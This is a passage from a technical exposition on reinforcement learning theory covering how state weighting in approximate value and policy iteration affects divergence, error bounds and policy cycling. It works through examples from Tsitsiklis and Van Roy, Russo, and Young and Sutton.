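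The general result appears in a short paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. For any sampling distribution that differs from the stationary distribution, there is a chain with that stationary distribution and a linear approximation for which the one-step method diverges. Other weightings can still be safe in a given problem, as the two-state example shows. Their earlier paper, *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996), had already included a counterexample to combining approximate values with dynamic programming. They credit Richard Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference learning, with pointing out that the counterexample would no longer hold if the states came from actual runs.

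Solving the equation V̂ = Π_w T V̂ directly instead of iterating avoids divergence. Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) does this from data. In the two-state example, it returns θ = 0 under almost any weights, including equal ones. However, the solution can be very inaccurate when the class can't represent the true values. Suppose the first state gives a reward of 0.1, so the true values are 0.1 and 0. With 96% of the weight on the second state and γ = 0.99, the direct solution is θ = −5, or values of −5 and −10. Its weighted error is about 500 times that of the best fit.

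### The smallest possible error multipliers

A better algorithm might avoid such errors. In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) ask how well any algorithm can do when the data come from a distribution other than the policy's own. They assume unlimited data, which removes sampling noise, and divide the algorithm's error by that of the best linear fit. This ratio is the approximation factor, and its ideal value is 1.

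Their settings differ in three ways. The data may cover every state or only some. The learner may identify each state or see only its features, which the paper calls aliasing. And the error may be the root mean square under the data distribution w or the largest error in any state. Three quantities appear in the results:

- a is the largest factor by which a transition step followed by the projection can enlarge a function in the weighted norm.
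- b is the smallest size of f − γΠ_w P_π f among functions f in the class with weighted size 1. If b is near zero, very different estimates nearly satisfy the same fitted equation.
- c measures the same kind of near-failure in terms of the parameters, with the features scaled to length at most 1. It is the smallest singular value of the matrix that LSTD inverts.

| States with data | What the learner sees | Factor, weighted norm | Factor, maximum norm |
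|---|---|---|---|
| All | Each state | 1 | 1 |
| All | Features only | √(1 + (γa/b)²) | 2/(1−γ) |
| Possibly only some | Either | √(1 + (γa/b)²) | 1 + (1+γ)/c |

LSTD attains the factors that contain a, b or c. The lower bounds match them to within about a factor of two in the difficult cases, where a/b is large or c is small. These bounds are worst-case results, meaning that on some problems with given values of these quantities, every algorithm has an error of about this size. A learner that can identify every state and has data from all of them can reconstruct the whole problem and calculate the best fit.

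Both quantities in the weighted norm, a and b, are necessary. If one state leads to a second and the data contain only the first, the reward that determines its value never appears. In this case a is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee a finite factor. To show that b is also necessary, Amortila and colleagues construct a five-state problem with data from three states, where a is finite but b is zero, and a range of representable value functions agrees with the data.

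One quantity is enough for the maximum norm because a small best error in that norm is a much stronger assumption. It ensures a good fit even in states without data, where a small weighted error guarantees nothing.

Aliasing causes errors even when every state has data. In the construction behind the lower bound, the first state gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second, which gives 0 forever. The only feature is a constant, so the learner can't distinguish the two states. If half the data come from each state, half the observed rewards are 1. The data would look exactly the same if both states gave 1 or 0 on a coin toss. In that second problem, both values are 50 at γ = 0.99, and a constant fits them exactly, so an algorithm with a finite factor must return 50 for these data.

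In the original problem the values are 1 and 0. The best constant is 0.5, with a root-mean-square error of 0.5. The answer of 50 has an error of 49.5, which is larger by a factor of 99. If 99% of the data come from the first state, the answer rises to 99 and the factor to about 985. A learner can keep the factor in the maximum norm to at most 2/(1−γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99, by building and solving a small model that treats all states with the same features as one state. Requiring the answer to be linear in the features raises the guaranteed factor by at most 1.

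These results concern estimating the whole value function. Estimating only the average return from the starting states is easier, and Amortila and colleagues leave open whether other assumptions could replace a, b and c. One such assumption is that the learner can represent how much more often each state occurs under the policy than in the data.

### Reweighting the data by the policy's occupancy

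That visit ratio is the basis of a method from van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*. Fitted Q-evaluation is the projected iteration applied to action values. From stored transitions, it repeatedly fits Q̂(s, a) to the reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next state, averaged over π's actions there. The new method leaves these targets alone and changes only the weights:

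1. Estimate, for each state-action pair, the ratio of its share of the target policy's discounted occupancy to its share of the data.
2. Multiply each transition's squared error by this ratio in the regression.
3. Repeat the regression with new targets and the same ratios.

In the restart distribution for this occupancy, states come from the data and actions come from the target policy. The occupancy's discount factor β may differ from γ.

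The proof closely resembles the one for stationary weights. The balance equation for η_π has β in place of γ. Its restart term is nonnegative, so the distribution one step after η_π is at most η_π/β everywhere. A transition step can therefore increase squared differences, weighted by η_π, by a factor of at most 1/β. Discounting makes the contraction factor γ/√β, which is below 1 whenever β exceeds γ². Projection onto a closed convex class in the same norm preserves the contraction.

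Setting β = γ gives a factor of √γ, or about 0.995 at γ = 0.99. Under this guarantee, shrinking an error by a given amount takes twice as many rounds as it would with a factor of γ. Moving β towards 1 brings the factor closer to γ, but the ratios may vary more, which makes the regression noisier. In the two-state example, restarting equally often from each state gives the second state 99.5% of the occupancy. Each fit then multiplies θ by 0.991, so the iteration converges.

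Van der Laan and Kallus bound the error of the limit by 1/(1−√γ) times the best achievable error, a multiplier of about 200 at γ = 0.99. For a linear class, the Pythagorean argument above improves this to 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 at the same γ. In both cases the error is the root mean square under the occupancy.

If the class also allows adding any constant to the estimate, exact occupancy weights with β = γ give the correct average value over the restart distribution, even when the individual values are wrong. Fitting the constant makes the average gap between estimate and target zero, and the balance equation then makes the average value correct. In the aliased example, the first state has 0.5% of the occupancy, and the fitted constant is 0.005/(1−0.99) = 0.5 instead of 50. This is consistent with the lower bound because calculating the ratios requires telling the two states apart.

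### Errors in the estimated ratios

In practice the ratios are estimates too. Van der Laan and Kallus show that in each round, the relative error in the ratios matters only in combination with the part of the target that the class can't represent. The effect of this error disappears if the ratios are exact or if Bellman completeness holds, meaning that the class can represent the target computed from any of its members. Completeness is hard to achieve by enlarging the class, because each added function creates a new target that the class must also represent.

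A weaker condition is that the function class contains the true action values. When this holds and the fitted functions are suitably smooth, errors in the ratios have a much smaller effect. For linear classes, small enough errors then slow the contraction but add no lasting bias. Ordinary fitted Q-evaluation in effect sets every ratio to 1, and more data doesn't reduce the error in those ratios.

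If every estimated ratio is within a fraction ε of the true one, the contraction factor is multiplied by at most √((1+ε)/(1−ε)). With β = γ = 0.99, this bound guarantees contraction only if ε is below about 0.5%, and at γ = 0.9 the limit is about 5%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fits can remain stable with much larger errors. In the two-state example at γ = 0.99, the first state's weight could be more than seven times its correct value before the fits diverged.

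The estimates also depend on coverage, since no reweighting can recover state-action pairs missing from the data. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest raising the estimated ratios to a power between 0 and 1, which moderates extreme weights but makes the match to the occupancy less exact.

### Experiments with occupancy weights

Two of their experiments use exact ratios to isolate the effect of the weights. The first adapts a seven-state example by Leemon Baird, in which one action leads to a hub and the other leads to one of six spokes at random. The target policy always goes to the hub. As the policy that collected the data went there less often, ordinary fitted Q-evaluation converged slowly or diverged, while the weighted version remained stable.

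The second uses randomly generated problems with 100 states, four actions and five features. The features can represent the true action values, but the function class is not Bellman complete. The unweighted method diverged at high discount factors and the weighted one didn't, so features that can represent the true values were not enough for stability without the weighting.

The third experiment uses estimated ratios in a noisy version of CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. There are 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each. Reweighting reduced the average error in the policy's estimated value by 14.2%, from 6.00 to 5.15, and gave a better estimate in 44 of the datasets. The highest reward is 3 per step and γ is 0.98, so no value can exceed 150.

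The weights reduced precision somewhat, since a typical weighted dataset was only as precise as an equally weighted one with about three quarters as many transitions. The mismatch in this test was mild, because the two policies differ only in how randomly they choose between the same actions. The test is evidence that learned ratios improve accuracy modestly, but the evidence that weighting prevents divergence comes from the small problems, which used exact ratios.

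The theory covers only convex function classes, so it excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size. It also relies on how often the policy under evaluation visits each state, whereas the next policy's visits matter for a greedy update. When the policy changes along with the estimates, its visits change too, and *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) finds that the contraction then generally holds only near the solution.

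## How much can a fixed weighting cost?

With fixed weights, every round minimises the same weighted error, and one dataset can serve all the rounds. But in an example by Russo, uniform weights and fitting errors of at most 0.5 lead to policies that lose more than 30 per step.

### What speaks for fixed weights

The main attraction of fixed weights is that a designer can keep weight on every state that some later policy might need. If the weights instead follow the current policy, a state drops out of the fit as soon as the policy stops visiting it. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of coverage to prove a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, a form of approximate value iteration that fits action values. Like Munos's bounds, the guarantee requires a finite concentrability coefficient C, in this case for state-action pairs. After many rounds, the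 shortfall from V∗ is at most √C/(1−γ)² times the root-mean-square fitting error. With n transitions, the part of that error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the part due to the function class remains.

For linear classes, a designer can do better than weighting all state-action pairs evenly. Let φ(s, a) be a pair's vector of d features, let w(s, a) be its weight, and let G = Σ w(s, a) φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ. If every training target is within ε of some linear function, the weighted least-squares fit at any pair is within ε√(φᵀG⁻¹φ) of that function. *Approximate Policy Iteration*, a set of lecture notes from RL Theory, uses a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to choose the weights. By this theorem, some weighting, called an optimal design, keeps √(φᵀG⁻¹φ) at or below √d for every pair, and no weighting can guarantee a smaller bound.

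The optimal design depends only on the features, so the same weights work for every policy. However, according to the notes, general methods for finding the design take time proportional to the number of state-action pairs. The argument also works only with returns from complete simulated runs, because with bootstrapped targets the best design would probably depend on the policy.

Fixed weights are also common in approximate linear programming, which fits values by solving a linear program. But *Dual-Based Weight Selection for Approximate Linear Programming* (Li, Cire and colleagues, 2026) reports large gaps between the usual weights and adaptive ones.

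### A chain of twin states

Russo's example is a chain of m positions. Each position s has an original state and a twin, which share a group. There are two actions:

- Move leads to the original state one position down and earns 0.
- Stay leads to the original state at the same position. In the original state it earns r(s), where r(1) = 0 and r(s) = γr(s−1) − c for every higher position. In the twin it earns r(s) + ε.

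Position 1 has only the action Stay. Written out, the reward for staying is

r(s) = −c (1−γ^(s−1)) / (1−γ)

so staying costs more the further up the chain the agent is. The recursion also means that staying at s forever is worse, by c per step, than moving down one position and staying there forever. From any original state the best policy is to move down to position 1, where staying is free, so the optimal value is 0.

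Both states at a position have the same next states, so under every policy their action values differ by ε for Stay and by 0 for Move. This makes ε the aggregation error. With uniform weights, the fit gives each group the average of its two values. This average is exact for Move, but for Stay it is ε/2 too high in the original state and ε/2 too low in the twin. Since the two true values for Stay are ε apart, any single fitted value must be off by at least ε/2 in one of the states, so no other weighting has a smaller maximum error.

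### Why the policy alternates

Let m be odd and c = ε/2, and break ties in favor of Stay. Suppose the first policy stays at even positions and moves at odd positions from 3 upwards. The table compares the two actions in the original states, with numbers for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

| Position | Current action | True value of Stay minus Move | Fitted difference | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7, … | Move | −c = −0.5 | 0 | Stay |
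| 2 | Stay | −c/(1−γ) = −50 | −49.5 | Move |
| 4, 6, 8, … | Stay | −c(1+γ)/(1−γ) = −99.5 | −99 | Move |

At an odd position, the current policy moves down one place and stays there, which is worth γr(s−1)/(1−γ). Staying for one step before doing this is worth r(s) + γ²r(s−1)/(1−γ). Staying first therefore changes the value by r(s) − γr(s−1), which is −c by the recursion. The fit overstates the value of Stay by ε/2, which cancels this loss, and the tie goes to Stay.

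The action value of Stay accounts for only one step of staying, but the updated policy stays at every step and so incurs c each time. Its loss compared with the old policy adds up to c/(1−γ), or 50.

At any even position s ≥ 4, the current policy stays forever, for a value of r(s)/(1−γ). Moving would take the agent to an odd position, where the current policy moves once more and then stays, so the value of moving is γ²r(s−2)/(1−γ). Applying the recursion twice shows that staying is better by c(1+γ)/(1−γ), a gap far too large for an error of ε/2 to hide. From position 2, moving leads directly to the free position.

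The second policy therefore stays at odd positions and moves at even ones. In the next round, the tie is at the even positions, including position 2, and the large gap is at the odd ones. The third policy is the same as the first, so the policies cycle forever. Russo's proof puts the tie at position 2 one round too early and at one point reverses the relation between c and ε, but the corrected steps lead to the same cycle.

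The cycle doesn't depend on ties. It occurs for any c between (1−γ)ε/2 and ε/2 (0.005 and 0.5 here), although a smaller c makes the loss smaller.

### The size of the loss

With 101 positions, staying at the far end incurs a penalty of 31.7 per step, while the optimal policy incurs none. The other policy in the cycle moves down one position first, which reduces the per-period regret to 31.2 when starting from the far end. No fitted value is ever off by more than 0.5.

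Russo's theorem states the general result. There is a decision problem, a grouping and a first policy for which approximate policy iteration with uniform weights has, in the limit, a per-period regret of at least

γε / (4(1−γ))

in every round. This is 24.75 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The regret is an average over the starting distribution, and the proof assumes that more than half of all runs start in the original state at the far end of a long enough chain. One factor of one half in the bound comes from this assumption and the other from c = ε/2. If every run starts at the far end, 71 positions are enough to reach 24.75.

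The classical upper bound matches this up to a constant. For action values that are off by at most e, it limits the per-period regret to 2e/(1−γ), or 100 for e = 0.5. On a very long chain, Russo's policies lose up to 50 per step when they start at the far end. This is half the bound because the fit misestimates the value of only one of the two actions, while the bound allows for an error of e in both, in opposite directions.

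*Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) gives a similar chain, generalising one by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, on which the loss equals the classical bound. Its proof picks the worst errors, whereas in Russo's example they come from a least-squares fit. Russo's conclusion is also stronger, because both policies in his cycle are bad, while the Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis result allows good policies to appear between the bad ones. RL Theory's *From API to Politex* gives a lower bound of the same order for least-squares policy iteration with an optimal design. According to the notes, this bound holds even for state aggregation, where the algorithm again alternates between two policies.

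The loss grows with the horizon only if the chain is long enough. However close γ is to one, the penalty for staying never exceeds c(m−1) per step, which is 50 for 101 positions. The rewards in the example also grow with the horizon. Keeping every single-step penalty below 1 at γ = 0.99 requires shrinking ε to 0.02. The fitted values are then off by only 0.01, while the true values are as low as almost −100. From the far end of a long chain, the resulting policies still lose nearly 1 per step, close to the most that any policy could lose.

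### How an optimal policy gets worse

Russo also ran the method on 200 states (100 positions), with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The second iteration reached an optimal policy. Performance then kept getting worse until the method began alternating endlessly between two policies.

The reasoning in the table applies to any starting policy. With c = ε/2, the new policy stays at a position exactly when the current policy moves there but stays one position below. If the current policy moves at both positions, staying for one step is worse than moving by at least c(1+γ), which is more than the fitting error can offset. If the current policy already stays at the position, moving looks better by a wide margin.

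Suppose the first policy stays everywhere. By this rule, the second policy moves everywhere, which is optimal from the original states. But the agent always stays at position 1, so the third policy stays at position 2. The fourth stays at position 3, the fifth stays at positions 2 and 4, and the highest position where the policy stays rises by one each round. An agent that starts at position 100 moves down to the first position where the policy stays, and stops there.

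| Policy | Highest position above 1 where it stays | Per-period regret from position 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | none | 0 |
| 3rd | 2 | 0.19 |
| 11th | 10 | 1.8 |
| 51st | 50 | 11.8 |
| 101st | 100 | 31.5 |

From then on the regret alternates between 31.5 and 31.0. The fitting error is 0.5 for Stay and 0 for Move in every round, including the round with the optimal policy, so someone who monitored only the fit would see no change. Measuring each policy's return and keeping the best policy would work here, because the method passes through an optimal policy, but it wouldn't help if the method started inside the cycle. In the same simulation, a policy gradient method with the same groups converged to an optimal policy, for reasons a later section explains.

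### The weight on the twins

No action leads to a twin, so a run can be in one only at its first step. But uniform weights give the twins half the weight in every group. Russo suggests that this weighting caused the problem, and that weighting states by how often the current policy visits them would give the twins little weight and make the fit accurate in the original states.

If the twin has a share p of its group's weight, the fit overstates Stay in the original state by pε. The greedy update can then choose Stay only if pε is at least c, so when c = ε/2, it can't choose Stay if p is below one half. If the twins had 49% of the weight and the original states 51%, a single update would produce the optimal policy from any starting policy, and later updates would keep it. These weights are also fixed, so the example doesn't show that every fixed weighting fails.

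A smaller c can bring the cycle back, but for any c, the per-period regret from an original state is at most pε/(1−γ) after the first update. For ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 50 when the twins have half the weight (p = 0.5) and 1 when they have 1% (p = 0.01).

Visit-based weights don't always make p small. Under the alternating policies, no state leads into a position where the policy moves, because the policy stays at the position above it. The original state at that position, like its twin, is therefore visited only by runs that start in it. If runs are equally likely to start in either, both have the same discounted occupancy, p is one half, and the cycle continues. Russo's remedy works here only if runs start in the original states more often than in the twins.

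An optimal design can't solve the problem either, because it depends only on the features, and a state and its twin have the same features. In state aggregation, the design requires equal total weight on every group but doesn't specify how to divide that weight within a group, and the loss in this example depends entirely on that division.

### Fixed weights with a different update

The loss also depends on how a method uses the fitted values. The method in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) changes the action in a state only if the fitted values guarantee an improvement. If every fitted value is within ω of the truth, the best action's fitted value must exceed the current action's by more than 2ω. For rewards between 0 and 1, enough rounds of this bring the per-period regret below 5ω, compared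 with a classical bound of 200ω at γ = 0.99.

On Russo's chain with uniform weights, ω is 0.5, so the lead must exceed 1. The ties no longer cause a switch to Stay, but the leads of 49.5 and more still cause a switch to Move, so one update gives the optimal policy. The extra factor of the horizon is therefore not due to fixed weights alone. However, the method requires a known error limit that holds in every state. It also needs more memory, because each new policy refers back to the previous one wherever the lead was too small.

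Another option is to treat each group as a single state of a smaller decision problem. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes each transition in this problem as drawing a member of the group according to the weights, applying the action there, and recording only the group of the next state. With fixed weights the smaller problem never changes, so exact policy iteration on it converges. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise notes that aggregation can prevent the oscillations that are common when temporal-difference methods evaluate the policies. On Russo's chain with equal weights, staying in group 1 earns 0.5 per step in the smaller problem and staying in any other group earns at most 0, so the best policy moves everywhere, which is correct. But convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. Van Roy showed that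 approximate value iteration with fixed weights can converge and still have per-period regret that grows with the horizon.

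## What is gained when the weights match the policy that results?

Van Roy compared two kinds of solution to approximate value iteration under state aggregation. One uses fixed weights, and the other weights each state by how often the solution's own policy visits it in the long run. Matching the weights to the policy lowers the upper bound on the loss by a factor of 2/(1−γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99. The comparison applies to solutions regardless of how they were found, and some problems have no matched solution.

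### The guarantee under fixed weights

Each round replaces the current estimate V̂ with Π_w T V̂, where T now computes each state's target with the best action instead of a fixed policy's. The method fits state values, and the greedy policy looks one step ahead from each actual state. The policy can therefore choose different actions in two states of the same group, unlike in Russo's chain, where states in a group share action values.

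Under aggregation, this iteration converges for any fixed weights that give every group a positive total weight. Computing the targets multiplies the largest difference between two estimates of the value function by at most γ, and averaging within groups can't increase that difference.

Let E be the best approximation error, the smallest value of max_s |V∗(s) − f(s)| that any function f with one value per group can achieve. It equals half the largest gap between the optimal values of two states in one group. Since TV∗ = V∗, and a group's average of V∗ is within 2E of every member's value, the limit V̂ satisfies

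max_s |V̂(s) − V∗(s)| ≤ γ max_s |V̂(s) − V∗(s)| + 2E

The largest error is therefore at most 2E/(1−γ). A greedy policy can lose up to 2γ times this error at each step, which gives

per-period regret from the worst state ≤ 4γE/(1−γ)

The multiplier is 396 at γ = 0.99. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved the underlying bounds in 1996 for any way of sampling states within the groups. They suspected that a good choice of sampling distribution could do much better than the worst case, but wrote that the relationship was not yet clearly understood.

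### Weights that depend on the solution

In a matched solution, the values V̂ solve V̂ = Π_d T V̂, and the weights d are the stationary distribution of the policy π that is greedy for V̂. These weights are self-consistent because the policy determines the weights, the weights determine the values, and the values lead back to the same policy.

If such a solution exists and d gives every group some weight, Van Roy proves that

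(1−γ) Σ_s d(s) [V∗(s) − V_π(s)] ≤ 2γE

At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 1.98, and it never exceeds 2, however long the horizon. Because E also stays bounded as γ approaches one, the loss is guaranteed to stay bounded too.

The proof starts from the fact that each group's fitted value is the weighted average of its members' targets. The projection therefore leaves the overall weighted average unchanged. Because π is greedy for V̂, the targets are the rewards under π plus γ times the fitted values of the next states. One more step of π leaves d unchanged, so averaging over next states gives the same result as averaging over current ones:

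Σ_s d(s) V̂(s) = Σ_s d(s) (TV̂)(s) = g + γ Σ_s d(s) V̂(s)

Here g is the average reward per step under π. Solving for the average fitted value gives g/(1−γ). The policy's true values V_π satisfy the same balance equation, so they have the same average. The fitted values can therefore be correct on average even if they are wrong in every state.

This makes it possible to replace V_π with TV̂ in the average loss:

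Σ_s d(s) [V∗(s) − V_π(s)] = Σ_s d(s) [V∗(s) − (TV̂)(s)] ≤ γ max_s |V∗(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 2γE/(1−γ)

Multiplying by 1−γ gives the theorem. The errors in individual states can still be as large as 2E/(1−γ), so matched weights don't improve the guarantee on the fit. They remove the second part of the fixed-weight argument, in which the greedy policy loses up to 2γ times the error at every time step.

The proof uses aggregation in its final inequality, which relies on the earlier bound on the largest error. The average would also be correct for any linear class that contains the constant functions. But Van Roy points out that no comparable bound is available for general linear classes, even with stationary weights, and he leaves open whether the result extends to them.

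### Average regret and worst-case regret

The fixed-weight bound limits the regret from the worst starting state, while the matched bound limits the average regret, with states weighted by how often the policy visits them. A policy could therefore have low average regret but high regret from a state it rarely visits.

Regret is never negative, so if a state has a share p of the visits, the matched bound limits the regret from that state to 2γE/p. At γ = 0.99, this is 396E for a state with 0.5% of the visits. For rarer states, the fixed-weight bound is tighter, and it also applies to matched solutions.

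As γ approaches one, the difference between the two measures disappears. The value of a policy splits into two parts:

V_π(s) = g/(1−γ) + h(s)

The first part is the long-run average reward accumulated over the horizon. The second part, the differential value, is the advantage or disadvantage of starting in s, and it stays bounded. Multiplying by 1−γ leaves only the long-run average, so the starting state no longer matters.

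If the crew never replaces the machine from the first section, its per-period regret at γ = 0.9 is 0.189 from the good state and 0.231 from the worn state. At γ = 0.99 the two are already 0.288 and 0.293, and both approach 0.3 as γ approaches 1.

This argument holds only if the policy has the same long-run average reward from every state. Van Roy assumes that some policy leads from any state to any other, but a greedy policy may still get stuck in one of several separate regions. The two measures may then differ.

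### The example with odd and even groups

Van Roy's example has 2n states in two groups, the odd-numbered and the even-numbered. Leaving aside some rare random moves, it works as follows:

- State 1 leads back to itself and earns 0.
- State 2 offers a choice. Leaving leads to state 1 and earns 0, while staying costs κ.
- Every other odd state leads to state 1 and earns −2Δ.
- Every other even state leads to state 2 and earns 2Δ.

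The best policy leaves state 2. The optimal values are then 0 for states 1 and 2, −2Δ for the other odd states and 2Δ for the other even ones, so E equals Δ. With eight states, Δ = 1, κ = 10 and γ = 0.99, three sets of group values give these comparisons in state 2:

| Group values | Odd | Even | Staying in state 2 | Leaving state 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution under uniform weights | −150 | −100 | −109 | −148.5 | stay |
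| Solution under matched weights | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | leave |
| Closest fit to V∗ | −1 | 1 | −9.01 | −0.99 | leave |

Under uniform weights, the odd group's average reward is −1.5, because three of its four states lose 2 and state 1 loses nothing. The loss of 2 happens only once, on the way to state 1. But the fit can't distinguish state 1 from the rest of its group, so it counts a loss of 1.5 at every step, which adds up to −150. The even group averages −1 per step, including the loss for staying. Moving to state 1 therefore looks much worse than staying in state 2, so the policy stays and loses 10 per step, although it would lose nothing per step in state 1.

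Under matched weights, state 1 carries nearly all the weight in the odd group and state 2 nearly all the weight in the even group, so the one-off rewards of the other states barely affect the fit. The matched values are off by 2 in those other states, twice the smallest achievable maximum error, but this doesn't affect the choice in state 2. The theorem by itself also rules out staying, since that policy would lose about 10 per step and the theorem allows a loss of at most 1.98.

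With eight states, uniform weights lead to staying for any κ below about 11.5. This threshold rises with the number of states, because states 1 and 2 then make up a smaller part of their groups. With 10,000 states in each group it is about 392, and it approaches 4γΔ/(1−γ) = 396 as the groups grow, so the fixed-weight bound is tight. But for a fixed number of states, the threshold stops growing as γ approaches one, and with eight states it never exceeds 12.

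The random moves make every state reachable. State 1 occasionally leads to state 2, and any step has a small probability of ending in a reset to a uniformly random state. Van Roy lets both probabilities go to zero, but the matched result also requires resets to be much rarer than moves from state 1 to state 2. If the two are equally rare in the eight-state version, resets give the other even states 20% of their group's weight. In that case, no matched solution exists for κ below about 0.49, because the weights from leaving lead to a policy of staying, and the weights from staying lead to a policy of leaving.

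### Problems without a matched solution

Van Roy acknowledged that a matched solution may not exist, although in 2006 he knew of no published example with state aggregation. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives a simple one. Every episode starts in state A. Going left leads through B then D, and going right leads through C then E. The reward still to come is 0 from B, 1 from D, 2 from C and 3 from E, so going right is better by 2. The aggregation groups B with E, and C with D.

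| Policy that sets the weights | Fitted value of B and E | Fitted value of C and D | Greedy choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (visits B and D) | 0 | 1 | right |
| Right (visits C and E) | 3 | 2 | left |

Values fitted with either policy's visits as weights favour the other policy, so neither policy is self-consistent. In both rows, the fit is exact in every state the policy visits, but the state on the other path gets its value entirely from the state it is grouped with, which causes the problem. Young and Sutton use undiscounted episodes, but they note that their main conclusions also hold for discounted and average rewards.

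The other condition, that the visits reach every group, can fail too. If the policy never enters a group, the weighted average for that group is zero divided by zero, and the fitted value can be anything. If that value is far too low, the policy could avoid the group indefinitely.

### Randomised exploration

Van Roy deals with both problems by making the policy slightly random. Let q(s, a) be the one-step lookahead value of action a under V̂, and let k be the number of actions in s. The policy chooses a with a probability proportional to

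exp( (k−1) q(s, a) / (eτ) )

where e is about 2.718 and τ > 0 sets the amount of exploration. This form guarantees that the average lookahead value falls at most τ below the maximum. In the worn machine, for example, replacing leads keeping by 0.23. With exact values and τ = 0.1, the policy replaces the machine 70% of the time, and its average lookahead value is 0.07 below the best.

The targets in the fit use the same average over actions instead of the maximum. The resulting equation has a solution for any τ > 0. A greedy policy jumps from one action to another when the fitted values cross, which is why the example above has no solution. With exploration, the action probabilities, the visits and the fitted values all change continuously. Young and Sutton explain that such existence proofs rest on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself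 leaves at least one point unchanged.

Every action now has some probability, so every state gets some weight and the coverage condition holds automatically. The bound becomes

(1−γ) Σ_s d(s) [V∗(s) − V_π(s)] ≤ 2γE + τ

where π is the exploring policy and d its stationary distribution. With E = 1, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 2.08.

A solution that exists only because of exploration can still be poor. In Young and Sutton's example, as τ goes to zero, the solution approaches a policy that goes right 29% of the time. Both groups then have a fitted value of about 0.59, so the fitted values don't favor either path. The policy earns an average of 0.59 per episode, whereas always going right would earn 2.

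### Average reward

The same approach works without discounting. The aim is then to maximise the long-run average reward, and the fit approximates the differential values h∗ of the optimal policy. With targets computed at γ = 1, the equation is

V̂ = Π_d (T_τ V̂ − ĝ)

where T_τ computes the targets with exploration and ĝ is an estimate of the best average reward, solved for together with V̂. Van Roy takes the limit of the exploration bound as γ approaches one and obtains

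g∗ − g_π ≤ 2 min_f max_s |h∗(s) − f(s)| + τ

Here g∗ is the best average reward, and f ranges over functions with one value per group. He describes this as the first performance bound for approximate value iteration with an average-reward objective. The fixed-weight theorem gives no useful average-reward bound, because its right-hand side becomes infinite in the same limit.

When the groups are coarse, the bound still allows matched solutions with bad policies. Young and Sutton give a second version of their example, in which the reward still to come from D is −1 instead of 1. Going left is then self-consistent and going right isn't, although going right still earns 2 more per episode. If each three-step episode leads straight into the next, the matched solution loses two thirds of a reward unit per step. The best approximation error is about 1.83, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 3.67.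 Matched weights limit the loss in proportion to the error caused by the grouping, but they don't guarantee the best available policy.

### Reaching a matched solution

Fixed weights give a weaker guarantee on performance, but a simple sampling method is certain to converge to the solution. The method draws states independently from w and moves each sampled state's group value a small step towards the target.

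To match the weights to the policy, Van Roy proposes a form of temporal-difference learning. The agent follows the exploring policy for the current values, and after each visit to a state it moves the value of that state's group towards the target with exploration. As in the evaluation of a single policy, the weights come from how often the agent visits each state. If the values converge under suitable step sizes, they solve the matched equation and the better bound applies.

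But nothing guarantees that they settle. The title of Van Roy's earlier conference version, *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, is therefore stronger than its theorems, which compare the possible end points of the two methods. In 2006, no known algorithm was guaranteed to solve the matched equation for a broad class of problems, with or without exploration. Recomputing the weights after every greedy update can make the policy cycle forever, as it does between left and right in Young and Sutton's first example.

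*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2019) later avoided the question of convergence. It shows that, for an optimistic form of Q-learning in episodes of fixed length, the loss per step is eventually at most a constant times the largest gap between optimal action values within a group. The same constant holds for any episode length.

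## Why can weighting by the current policy's visits still produce bad updates?

Van Roy's guarantee for matched weights applies once the weights and the policy agree. Until then, approximate policy iteration weights states by the current policy's visits and uses the fit to choose a different policy. The fit is accurate in states the current policy often visits. Errors in states it never visits add nothing to the weighted total, so the fitted values there depend entirely on how the approximation generalises from other states. But the greedy update compares the current policy's path with paths that policy doesn't take. If the fit overestimates the value of one of those paths, the next policy leads to the states where the fit was unreliable.

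### Three examples with the same paths

Young and Sutton show the harm with three small examples, two of which appeared in the last section. Each episode goes from A either left through B and D or right through C and E. B and E share one fitted value, and C and D share another. The step out of A earns nothing. Going left earns 0 in total and going right earns 2, so in all three examples the reward still to come is 0 from B and 2 from C. The examples differ only in how much of each total comes on the last step, out of D or E.

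Let ρ now be the probability that the current policy goes right (earlier sections used the letter for the starting distribution). An episode visits B and D with probability 1−ρ, and C and E with probability ρ. The fitted value of a group is the weighted average of its two members, so

fitted value of B and E = (1−ρ) × 0 + ρ × (last reward from E)

fitted value of C and D = ρ × 2 + (1−ρ) × (last reward from D)

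The greedy update in A compares the fitted values of B and C and picks the path with the higher one.

| Example | Last reward from D | Last reward from E | Fitted value of B | Fitted value of C | Greedy choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless switching | 1 | 3 | 3ρ | 1+ρ | right if ρ < 1/2, left if ρ > 1/2 |
| Two resting points | −1 | −1 | −ρ | 3ρ−1 | left if ρ < 1/4, right if ρ > 1/4 |
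| Worst case | −1 | 3 | 3ρ | 3ρ−1 | always left |

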